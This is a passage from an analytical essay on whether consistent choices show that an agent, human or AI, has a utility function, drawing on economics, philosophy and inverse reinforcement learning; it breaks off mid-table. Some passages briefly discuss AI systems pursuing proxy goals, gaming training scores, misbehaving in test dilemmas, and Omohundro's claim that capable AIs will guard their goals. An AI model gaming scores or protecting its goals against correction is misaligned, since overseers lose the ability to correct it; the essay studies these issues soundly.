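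Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They tested older versions of Claude in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on it but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. So a model could score well after learning something narrow, and the training most like the test did not carry over best. These results are about behaviour and don't settle whether language models contain representations of value.

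### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their distinction with human evolution. Selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who care about many other things and use contraceptives. Neural network training is similar in one important respect, because it also acts on results without directly specifying what the resulting agent will value. Either process can therefore produce an agent that pursues a proxy, and this becomes visible only when circumstances change.

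People disagree about what else the comparison between evolution and AI training supports. In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Quintin Pope points out that evolution changes genomes, which affect how a brain learns but contain little of what it will know. People acquire most of their knowledge and many of their desires within one lifetime. Training changes a network's own parameters in many small steps. Pope thinks this is more like a person's learning than a species' evolution, and that the failure of humans to value reproduction is therefore weak evidence about what to expect from AI.

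This is a good reason not to estimate a probability of failure from human history. But learning within a lifetime can also leave a gap between what an agent was shaped to maximise and what it values. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing after it no longer wants the food. The agents that ran past the coin also learned through small changes to their own parameters, not through evolution.

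Another difference is that a hummingbird can't detect its own fitness, so selection could never have made it choose flowers by their effect on fitness. A language model, however, may have read detailed descriptions of how developers train and score models like it. That could make it easier for the model to learn what its developers intended, but also to learn to pursue a high score in ways they didn't intend.

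Developers also have an advantage over natural selection because they can look ahead. If they suspect that a system has learned the wrong goal, they can train it on cases where that goal and the intended one would lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made their agents much less likely to ignore it. But they knew which two goals to separate. With a system trained on millions of varied tasks, there may be many possible goals that nobody has thought of.

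## Is a utility function a state of mind or a summary of behaviour?

Developers who ask which goal a system has learned may want to know what it would do if two possible goals called for different actions, or they may want to know what inside the system makes it act that way. The agents that ran past the coin had the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level if a goal is just a pattern in what an agent does, but perhaps not if a goal has to be something inside the agent. Economists and philosophers disagree in a similar way about preferences, and their disagreement affects how much we can conclude from consistent choices.

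### Economics without the mind

In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics. Economists widely thought that nobody could measure it, so he wanted to base the theory of demand on rules that anyone could check by looking at purchases. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how this work led back to utility functions. Samuelson's rule, the weak axiom, did not imply everything that the older theory implied about demand. Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with a stronger rule, but any shopper who obeyed it also had a utility function that would lead to the same purchases. Afriat later showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases.

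Behaviourists about preference think utility functions only describe choices. On their view, "the pigeon prefers peas to maize" means that it takes peas, or would take them, when both are available. The best-known recent defence is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: that only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory; that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory; and that a theory should describe choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

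Gul and Pesendorfer argue against using evidence from the brain. Suppose a brain scan leads someone to propose a new theory of saving. If the theory predicts different choices from the old one, they say, economists can test it by looking at choices, and otherwise economists have no reason to care which theory is true. Caplin and Dean think brain data can be useful, but in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data* they treat this argument as a test that any economist who uses such data has to pass.

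The dilemma is weak because evidence about how people choose can help us predict their choices before they make them. If we knew that the employer hires the first acceptable candidate, we would expect her to hire different people if she changed the order of interviews. We would have no reason to expect this if we knew only whom she had hired. Gul and Pesendorfer could correctly reply that her later choices would settle the matter, but an economist advising her on how to arrange the interviews would want to know before she chooses.

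Econlib (2006), an economics blog, gives another example. Economic theory leaves open whether people value money for itself or only for what it buys, and brain scans might help by showing whether people react to money as they do to immediate consumption. Dietrich and List object more generally that the evidence for a theory needn't be what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, economists could use only choices as evidence and still have theories about the states of mind that led to them.

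### Romeo at the tomb

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices don't reveal preferences unless we also know what the agent believes. In Shakespeare's play, Romeo finds Juliet drugged in a tomb, thinks she is dead, and drinks poison. He believes he is choosing between death and life without her, but she is about to wake up and he could have had a life with her. If a preference were just a choice, Romeo would prefer death to life with Juliet, which he doesn't.

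Mistakes like this also lead to bad predictions. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will be wrong about what he orders next.

Looking at more of Romeo's choices gives an observer good evidence about what he wants, but the observer still has to explain why he drank the poison. Earlier in the play, he climbs into the Capulets' orchard to see Juliet, although her family would kill him if they found him there. A man who takes that risk for a few minutes with her is unlikely to prefer death to a life with her. The obvious explanation is that he drank the poison because he thought Juliet was dead.

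Another reply is that we can work out beliefs from choices too. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between gambles. Suppose we offer Romeo one ticket that pays a ducat if Juliet wakes up and another that pays a ducat if she doesn't, and he finds them equally attractive. It looks as though he thinks she has an even chance of waking.

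That conclusion assumes that a ducat is worth the same to Romeo whether or not Juliet is alive. Suppose it is worth 9 to him if she wakes up and only 1 if she doesn't. If p is the probability he gives to her waking up, he will find the tickets equally attractive when

9p = 1 − p,

so p is 0.1. He is nearly certain that she is dead, but he has little use for money without her. The economist Robert Aumann raised a similar problem in a 1971 letter to Savage, about a man betting on whether his sick wife will survive. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so an observer can lower the probability of a situation and raise the utility of everything that happens in it without changing any prediction about choices. Savage's theorem gives a unique answer only because it assumes that a prize is worth the same in every situation.

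A behaviourist could instead treat beliefs as part of the circumstances of a choice. Saying that Romeo prefers life with Juliet to death would then mean that he would choose life with her if he believed it was available. The philosopher Francesco Guala objects that this reply brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to avoid.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, thinks behaviourists can bring back some mental states. Her "limited mentalism" uses the agent's beliefs to describe the options, but still treats preferences as patterns of choice between them. As Beck explains it, the description must be consistent with what the agent believes and include any feature the agent perceives that would affect its choice. Romeo would choose differently if he thought Juliet was alive, so the description of his options must mention her. He chose death over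 life without Juliet, and we can correctly infer that he prefers death to life without her.

Beck objects that the second condition brings back motives as well as beliefs. A feature affects Romeo's choice because he cares about it, so we have to know what he cares about to decide which features belong in the description. But we could find that out by changing what Romeo believes and watching what he does. We would need a way to find out his beliefs, but not a theory of his motives. Thoma's version of behaviourism therefore seems to survive the objection, though it gives up the idea that choices are all the evidence an economist needs.

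### What the theorems leave open

An agent's preferences can be represented in more than one way, even when they satisfy every axiom of a representation theorem and prizes are worth the same in every situation. The philosopher Lyle Zynda makes this point in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Suppose a pigeon can peck a left key that gives it 5 peas with probability 0.8, or a right key that gives it 10 peas with probability 0.3, and each pea has a utility of 1. The left key has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the right key 0.3 × 10 = 3, so a pigeon that maximises expected utility will peck the left key.

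Zynda replaces each probability p with a number b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for something the agent is sure won't happen to 10 for something it is sure will. These numbers are not probabilities, because the numbers for "I'll get peas" and "I won't" add up to 11, which is more than the 10 for certainty. The agent then multiplies each utility by b − 1 instead of p. The two probabilities become 8.2 and 3.7, and the keys score 7.2 × 5 = 36 and 2.7 × 10 = 27. Every score is nine times what it was, so the pigeon makes the same choices. We can therefore describe it as an expected utility maximiser with probabilities, or as something else with beliefs that don't obey the laws of probability.

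This can be more than a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because two agents could work in these different ways. One might store the number 0.8 and multiply by it, while another stored its square, 0.64, and took the square root whenever it had to choose. They would make the same choices, so only someone who examined their inner workings could tell them apart. Zynda concludes that anyone who thinks degrees of belief are real psychological states needs some reason besides the theorem to prefer the usual representation.

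Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg go further in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), rejecting the idea that these theorems show what beliefs and utilities are. One problem is that people violate the axioms. The students who violated the independence axiom evidently wanted more money rather than less, but they would have no utilities if having utilities just meant having preferences that satisfy the axioms.

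Meacham and Weisberg's other main point is that someone can satisfy every axiom, and so be representable as a maximiser of expected utility, without being one. The probability and utility functions that fit her preferences may not match what she believes and how much she wants things. For example, Romeo's bets could fit an even chance that Juliet will wake up, when he really thinks the chance is one in ten.

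We could close the gap by defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem provides. Then anyone who satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility by definition. A behaviourist will accept this, because she never meant anything more by the word. But under this definition, we can't use the theorem to conclude that a rational person weighs how much she wants things by how likely she thinks they are.

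### Could the pigeon take peas because it prefers them?

If preferring peas just means choosing them, then "the pigeon took the peas because it preferred them" seems to mean that it took them because it took them. Economists use preferences to explain choices, so this circularity is a problem for behaviourists.

Vredenburgh (2020) argues in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that the objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. She recommends the view that we explain things by showing that many of them fit a few general patterns. When we say that the pigeon took peas over wheat because of its preferences, we relate that choice to a ranking that also accounts for many others. By the same standard, Kepler's laws explained something about the positions of the planets before anyone knew about gravity.

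Beck thinks economists want to find causes as well as patterns, and argues that choices are the wrong place to look for causes. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea and, as the independence axiom then requires, also chooses a coin-flip to win coffee over a coin-flip to win tea. If the first choice caused the second, changing only the first should change the second too. But if someone knocked her arm as she reached for the coffee and she picked up the tea, we would still expect her to choose the coin-flip for coffee. The likely explanation is that something else about her causes both choices, and it is natural to call that her preference.

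Some behaviourists respond that circumstances cause behaviour. When economists say that preferences explain behaviour, they could mean that people act differently in different situations. Guala gives an example that is awkward for this view. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to go ahead, but he thinks nobody else will give. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did.

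Behaviourists can describe the difference between Tony and Vince, because Tony would contribute if he expected others to and Vince would not. But Tony also regrets that there won't be a fair. Beck points out that we can use this regret to predict, before the neighbours change their behaviour, that Tony would contribute. If preferences are states of mind, it is obvious why his regret is relevant. A behaviourist can record that people who express regret often contribute later, but she has no obvious explanation of why.

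### Preferences as states of mind

Mentalists hold that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices. Hausman thinks the way economists use the word "preference" commits them to this view, whatever they may say about it. On his account, a preference is a "total subjective comparative evaluation". It is comparative because it ranks one option above another, and subjective because it ranks the options as the agent understands them. It is total because it includes everything that affects the agent's choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. The mountaineer may enjoy comfortable holidays more than cold, painful climbs, but she prefers the climbs if she ranks them higher after taking everything into account.

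Hausman also has an argument from game theory. Suppose Ann can keep £10 or pass it to Bob, who would then decide whether to split it with her or keep it all. Whether Ann passes the money depends on how she ranks three outcomes: she keeps it, Bob splits it, or Bob keeps it. Game theorists need a utility for each, but Ann never gets to choose between Bob's splitting the money and Bob's keeping it. Asking what she would choose if she could, as a behaviourist might, changes the outcome. If Ann decided to split the money, Bob would not have decided to share it with her, and his decision may be what she cares about.

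Dietrich and List make a more general case for mentalism. Physicists treat something they can't observe as real if their best theory requires it, unless they have a separate reason to doubt the theory. That was a good reason to believe in electrons. The best theories in economics require preferences, which rank options and, together with beliefs, motivate actions. Economists should therefore treat preferences as real, at least provisionally. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what is wrong with the theories, or why economics should be different from other sciences.

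Dietrich and List don't mean that economists should look for preferences in particular neurons. Suppose a cat comes into the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. We could try to trace the nerve signals from its nose to its legs, but it is easier and more useful to say that it wants to eat and thinks there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer have at most made a case for leaving the brain out of economics, and have mistaken it for a case for leaving out the mind. Some neuroeconomists go further than Dietrich and List and, as Spurrett notes, identify preferences with states of the brain.

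In this kind of mentalism, as Dietrich and List see it, a state that motivates an agent's choices in the way preferences do is at least a sign of a mental state. The car buyer's checklist motivates his choices, so they could say that he has preferences, even though he never gives a car a number. They accept that theories simplify the states they describe, just as a physicist's model simplifies a planet.

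Dietrich and List also want theories to describe the process behind choices correctly where possible. They borrow a distinction from the economist Peter Wakker, who calls a model that predicts choices correctly "homeomorphic" if its parts match the process that produces those choices and "paramorphic" if they don't. For the car buyer, the formula 4a + 2b + c is a paramorphic model and the checklist is a homeomorphic one. When several explanations fit the same choices, Dietrich and List recommend looking for other evidence, such as choices in new situations, what people say about their reasons and sometimes brain data. They think consistent choices are a good reason to attribute preferences but don't settle which account of those preferences is correct.

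Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be ordinary mental states. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next day to stay calm for an important meeting. To make these choices consistent, we have to describe her as preferring coffee on a day without an important meeting and tea on a day with one. But on the first day she may not have thought about meetings. Her liking for coffee is a better explanation of that day's choice than a preference for coffee on days without important meetings.

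Thoma adds that people choose in many ways, including by habit, on impulse and after long thought, and that researchers also apply decision theory to rats and pigeons. A behaviourist can use the same theory for all of them if their choices are consistent, whereas a mentalist may first have to find out whether they have the right states of mind. This gives the behaviourist an advantage when we know little about an agent's psychology, but only because the behaviourist claims less.

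Beck answers that a mental state doesn't have to be conscious or to come up every time the agent chooses. Whatever would have made the woman switch to tea was part of her on the first day too, even though nothing set it off. We could call that whole mechanism her preference. Thoma anticipates this answer and thinks it adds nothing to the statement that she would choose tea if she had a meeting. Beck replies that it tells us something about what caused her choices. Saying that she always gives coffee a higher utility than tea rules out any mechanism that responds to meetings. Her choices on days without meetings fit both descriptions, so the descriptions must differ in what they imply about her, not just about the choices we have seen.

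Anderson (2016), in *Practical Reason and the Economic Account of Choice*, also keeps the mental state as simple as possible. He treats a preference as whatever state leads an agent to choose one outcome over another, or at least reliably accompanies that choice, and he expects many different experiences could count. Such accounts come closer to treating a preference as a tendency to choose as they specify less about the mental state.

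### Dispositions and patterns

In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), Guala describes preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causes. Fragility is also a disposition that can have different causes. A wine glass and a dry biscuit both break easily, but for different physical reasons, and a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, two people may both prefer coffee to tea, one out of habit and the other after comparing them carefully. A firm's preference for one supplier over another might come from a voting rule.

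Treating preferences as dispositions to choose explains why economists can use preferences without agreeing on what they are. It also lets us say that Romeo prefers life with Juliet, since he is disposed to choose it if he thinks he can have it. The main worry is that dispositions don't explain much. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile only rules out a freak accident. To predict when a disposition will fail, we usually need to know what produces it. A person who drinks coffee out of habit may keep ordering it after she stops liking it, while a person who compares the drinks each time probably won't.

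The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this works reliably, and we would lose something important by describing the system in another way, then the system really does have those beliefs and desires. Spurrett calls this kind of view "attributionism", because it attributes beliefs and preferences based only on the pattern in an agent's behaviour.

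Dennett gives the example of a chess program whose critic complained that it thought it should get its queen out early. Dennett held that the critic was right about the program, even though no line of its code contained this rule. The habit came from many parts of the program working together, and an opponent who knew about it could use it to plan her game.

Spurrett counts economists in Samuelson's tradition as attributionists too, because they care only about patterns in behaviour. But Dennett differs from them in two ways. He attributes beliefs and desires together, so he can say that Romeo loves Juliet and thinks she is dead. He also requires the pattern to be robust. The ranking that fits the employer's hires stops fitting her choices when the order of interviews changes, so Dennett would have little reason to attribute it to her. The description "she wants someone good enough and doesn't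 want to keep looking" would still predict her choices well.

The obvious test case is Ned Block's machine, which holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. It seems to have no beliefs or preferences, but an attributionist who saw only its replies would have to say that it did. Dennett's usual response is that nobody could build such a machine, because the table would be impossibly large. The car buyer's checklist is short, so that response doesn't apply to it, and an attributionist should accept that he has preferences. If treating him as ranking cars predicts what he will buy from any lot, then he does rank them, whatever procedure he uses.

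Dennett also accepts that two interpretations could fit all of an agent's behaviour equally well, and that there would then be no fact about which was correct. This is harder to accept about Romeo. Either he thinks Juliet is almost certainly dead, or he thinks she has an even chance, and the difference matters. Dennett could point out that Romeo's grief and last words also count as behaviour, and leave little doubt about which he believes. We might have less evidence about the beliefs of an agent that only placed bets.

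Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, applies Dennett's approach to economics. He argues that psychologists use "choice" to mean something that happens in a person's mind, while economists use it to mean the way behaviour responds to changes in incentives, usually across a population. If a tax on cigarettes leads people to buy fewer of them, economists can describe and predict this without asking whether any smoker thought about the price. Ross's view fits much of what economists do, but a pattern in a population may not hold for any of its members. Becker's random shoppers also buy less of a good on average when its price rises. An attributionist can say that the group behaves like a shopper with a utility function, but would have to look at an individual's own choices before saying the same of that person.

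Samir Okasha suggests that the right interpretation may depend on how we are using decision theory. As Dietrich and List report his view, we have good reasons to take preferences as mental states when explaining what people do, but should take them as patterns of choice when advising people. One reason for the second claim is that if utilities just summarise consistent preferences, we can use the theory to advise people to be consistent without asking them to consult a scale they may not have. But a doctor who is unsure whether to operate may estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is to work out what she prefers. Those estimates have to mean something before she has a preference to summarise.

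### Doing without preferences

Eliminativists about preference agree with mentalists that preferences would have to be states inside the agent, but deny that such states exist, or at least that we need them to explain behaviour. They disagree with behaviourists about what "preference" means. An eliminativist and a behaviourist could agree that nothing in the cleaning robot compares its options. The behaviourist would still say that the robot has preferences, because its behaviour fits a ranking, and the eliminativist would deny that it has any.

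Spurrett lists Brooks and Sterelny among the eliminativists, along with the philosopher Andy Clark. Clark argues that much of the order in people's economic choices comes from their surroundings. He draws on a 1993 simulation by the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, in which computer programs traded by making random bids and offers, except that they couldn't trade at a loss. The market still produced almost all the possible gains from trade, about as much as when people did the trading. The market's rules produced most of the efficiency that we might have credited to the traders.

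This is a strong reason not to infer preferences from orderly results in a market. It is a much weaker argument that nobody has preferences, because the same market would also work well for traders who had them. It also doesn't explain how rats traded sugar against brain stimulation, or why the activity of some neurons in monkeys followed the animals' indifference curves. Eliminativism is most convincing about particular agents and behaviours, such as the cleaning robot or the sea slug that leaves its own eggs alone. It is false as a claim about all agents, because the chess program scores positions and uses the scores to pick its moves.

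So whether consistent choices show that an agent has a utility function depends on which of these claims we are making about it.

| Position | What "has a utility function" asserts | What evidence would support it | Is consistent choice enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The agent's choices fit a ranking of its options | Choices between options that the observer has described in advance | Yes |
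| Thoma's limited mentalism | The agent's choices fit a ranking of its options as the agent sees them | Choices, and evidence of what the agent believes about its options | No, we also need its beliefs |
| Guala's dispositions | Something about the agent would lead it to choose this way, given its beliefs | Choices in varied circumstances, and evidence of its beliefs | No, the choices might depend on circumstances that happened not to change |
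| Attributionism | Treating the agent as having these preferences and beliefs captures a robust pattern | Successful predictions in new situations | Only if the pattern is robust and predicts new behaviour |
| Mentalism | The agent has mental states that rank its options and help to cause its choices | Choices, reports and evidence about the process of choosing | No, though it gives some support |
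| Eliminativism | The agent has inner preference states, which eliminativists deny | Finding states that register value and affect choice | No, other mechanisms can produce it |

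## What can be inferred about an agent whose internals cannot be inspected?

On most of these accounts, we need to know something about an agent's beliefs or how it chooses before we can say that it has a utility function. We can't always find this out, because a company may keep the workings of its AI system secret or the system may not exist yet. Some AI researchers have argued that we can still predict that any very capable agent will act as if it had a utility function, because otherwise others could exploit it.

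### Paying to go in circles

A woman who pays a penny for each swap, from apple to banana to cherry and back to apple, ends up with the fruit she started with and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. A trader who repeated the three swaps with her a thousand times would make $30.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls trading like this a "dominated" strategy, because refusing every swap would have left the trader better off by their own standards.

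Trading at inconsistent rates is just as wasteful. Yudkowsky imagines that Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and only 5 apples, a loss of 3 apples. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, so no fixed exchange rate fits all her trades.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already applied this reasoning to AI in a 2008 talk. He argued that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or others will be able to take its resources and give it nothing in return (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Markets and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. But an AI system that could rewrite its own program could look for weaknesses nobody had exploited yet, and remove all of them if doing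 so didn't take too many resources.

### How much would an agent gain by being consistent?

A money pump works only on someone who cares only about the goods and the money, unlike the traveller who paid for a round trip because she wanted it. The victim must also judge each trade separately and accept it, and somebody must offer the trades in the right order. A trader could not have exploited the forager whose best choices among three kinds of prey went in a circle, because its preferences changed when all three were available.

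Philosophers have raised further doubts about how much a capable agent would gain from removing every inconsistency in its preferences. An inconsistency does the agent no harm until someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Consistency also gives little protection against most of the ways in which people take advantage of each other. A fraudster can lie to an agent with perfectly consistent preferences, and an investor who knows more about the stock market can make money at its expense. Many successful companies let their boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce circular preferences even when every member's own preferences are consistent.

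A machine that can redesign itself may also have a reason to leave its inconsistencies alone. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences can't have all three of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original machine considers worse.

Some axioms of expected utility theory have no known money pump. An agent might violate the continuity axiom by refusing to accept any risk of torture, however small, in exchange for a dollar. It would pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk. We might think it overcautious, but nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

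### Agents that can't compare everything

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that AI safety researchers have misunderstood the theorems they cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects their axioms with maximising expected utility and does not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

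Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

A trader might try to exploit this gap. The agent starts with the egg and $10. The trader offers the album for both, and the agent may accept, since it prefers neither. The trader then offers the egg and $9 for the album, and again the agent may accept. It would then have the egg and $9, when it could have kept the egg and $10.

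But the agent's preferences don't require it to make either trade. Thornley proposes that the agent protect itself by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and $10, it refuses the egg and $9 and keeps the album. It has no preference between the album and the egg with $9, so it doesn't give up anything it prefers by refusing.

Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B, as worse than A, and leaving it with C, which it likes even less than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead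 would have kept A.

A single series of trades may fit a complete ranking even if the agent doesn't have one. Someone who watched the agent trade the egg and $10 for the album, then refuse to trade the album for the egg and $9, could conclude that it ranked the album first. On another day, the same agent might keep the egg and $10 when the trader offered the album. An observer therefore needs to see several series of trades from the same starting position to find the gap in the agent's preferences.

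Some defenders of coherence arguments think Thornley's standard for a "theorem" is too demanding. Yudkowsky uses the word for a family of results, each connecting one way of avoiding self-defeating behaviour with one kind of consistency, so no single result has to establish all of expected utility theory. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thinks Thornley would need a stronger argument against completeness itself and against other ways of supporting it.

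Katja Grace defends a weaker conclusion in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks an inconsistent agent that keeps losing things it wants has a reason to revise its preferences. This is plausible for losses that the agent notices and can prevent without giving up more than it saves. But that reason may disappear well before the agent becomes an expected utility maximiser, because Thornley's policy prevents the loss while leaving the agent's preferences incomplete.

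### What the argument would show if it worked

Even if the argument worked, its conclusion would be about the pattern of an agent's behaviour. Yudkowsky makes this clear with Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert paid $1 million for a transplant that saves one life but refused $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more lives by moving the money. A Robert who always spent his money well would therefore act as if he put a consistent price on a life. (Yudkowsky allows for exceptions when an option is too big for the budget.)

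Robert may never think about putting a price on a life. He might consider it taboo, and rearrange his spending until he can't find a way to save anyone else. If he funds everything on his list that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more than $600,000, and nothing on the list falls between, then any price between those two figures fits his decisions equally well.

Omohundro also claims that powerful AI systems will converge on an architecture with an explicitly represented utility function. He argues that a system that expects its later versions to rewrite themselves needs to be clear about its present goals, because otherwise a machine that loves books might one day turn into one that burns them. He expects such systems to guard their utility functions carefully. The later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also predicts that autonomous systems will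 represent their utility functions explicitly as they redesign themselves.

This argument doesn't follow from money pumps. It applies only to systems that can redesign themselves, and it assumes that writing down a utility function is the best way to keep the same goals. A system might instead test each new version by comparing its choices with the old version's.

### Many rewards, one policy

We can predict that an agent will act as if it had a utility function without knowing which one. Suppose we can't look inside the agent but know what it would do in every situation it could meet in its environment. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to work out what such an agent wants. It looks for the reward function behind a given policy, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds a policy that earns a lot of reward.

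*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Under any such function, the action the agent takes in each state must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to (Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides).

Many reward functions usually meet this condition. Suppose a mouse in a corridor of three cells always walks to the right-hand cell and stays there. It might get a reward of 1 in that cell and nothing elsewhere, or rewards of 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. It might even get no reward anywhere, since The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

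The first two possibilities lead to different predictions if someone blocks the right-hand cell. A mouse with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 will wait in the middle, while a mouse that is rewarded only on the right won't care which of the other two cells it is in. We can therefore find out which mouse we have by blocking the cell, though not from a record of the open corridor.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study an agent that chooses randomly but takes better actions more often. An observer can use the frequencies of its actions to infer how much better one action is than another. They show that if the agent has the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, the observer can recover its rewards up to a constant. However, the observer must already know how the agent turns rewards into choices.

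### Wanting to win and playing badly

If we don't know how an agent turns rewards into choices, we have to infer both the rewards and that process from its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function can fit any policy, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are.

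For example, a pigeon that takes peas before maize and maize before wheat might value peas at 3, maize at 2 and wheat at 1, with a planner that always picks the highest value. It would make the same choices if the values were -3, -2 and -1 and the planner always picked the lowest.

| Foods available | What the pigeon takes | Values if it picks the highest | Values if it picks the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
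| Peas, maize | Peas | 3, 2 | −3, −2 |
| Maize, wheat | Maize | 2, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Peas, wheat | Peas | 3, 1 | −3, −1 |
| Peas, maize, wheat | Peas | 3, 2, 1 | −3, −2, −1 |

A pigeon that chooses peas may love them and always choose what it most prefers, or it may hate them and always choose against its own preferences. Offering it more menus can't show which description is true, because both always predict the same choice.

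For the pigeon, the second description can reasonably be treated as a change of notation. A state that draws the pigeon towards peas, and acts like a preference in every other way, might as well be called a preference for peas, whatever sign we give it. This is harder to argue for an agent that makes mistakes. A chess novice who loses nine games out of ten may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and sometimes win by accident, and someone who wanted to help the novice would need to know which.

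We could also describe the novice as a perfect player of a different game, one that rewards exactly the moves she makes. This is the utility function that fits any behaviour, and it counts every blunder as a success. Or she may want nothing and just follow a fixed routine.

These descriptions seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse instead of excluding them. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the novice's play is a million characters long. Any program that specifies her planner and her rewards can reproduce her play once a few characters are added to apply the planner to the rewards, so it can't be much shorter than a million characters.

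But a program for one of the contrived descriptions needn't be much longer than a million characters either, because it can consist of the program for her play plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does". The contrived descriptions are therefore among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards also adds only a few characters, so the true description and its opposite are about equally simple.

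Armstrong and Mindermann think the description we would accept as correct is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how serious they are. One experiment found that thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to say how large this bias is for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, which suggests that a record of behaviour doesn't determine which choices are mistakes. They offer this part of their case as a conjecture, but their results about contrived and reversed descriptions are mathematical, given a reasonable programming language.

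A machine that tried to learn what people want and help them get it could fail badly. Whatever it did, its shortfall under some reward function that fits people's behaviour would be at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Yet people often agree about what someone else wants and where she went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share "normative assumptions", which we didn't learn from observation alone. For instance, we assume that a novice chess player who groans when she loses her queen wanted to keep it. The groan is just more behaviour, so it supports this conclusion only if we already take groans to be a sign of disappointment.

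### Agent or device?

Another approach is to ask whether a goal explains the agent's behaviour better than something simpler does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It treats a "device" as a rule that maps inputs to outputs and an "agent" as something that pursues a goal, perhaps imperfectly, then compares how well each kind of description predicts what a system did.

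The calculation needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a set of possible devices, a set of possible goals and a model of the environment. If M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the two sets of descriptions give to the observed actions, and the observer starts out thinking both equally likely, then

probability that the system is an agent = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In a device description, the triangle responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 situations, and there are more than 10^14 possible rules for responding to them. In an agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the four balloons and usually takes a shortest path. The table shows how badly each kind of description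 predicted the triangle's path, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
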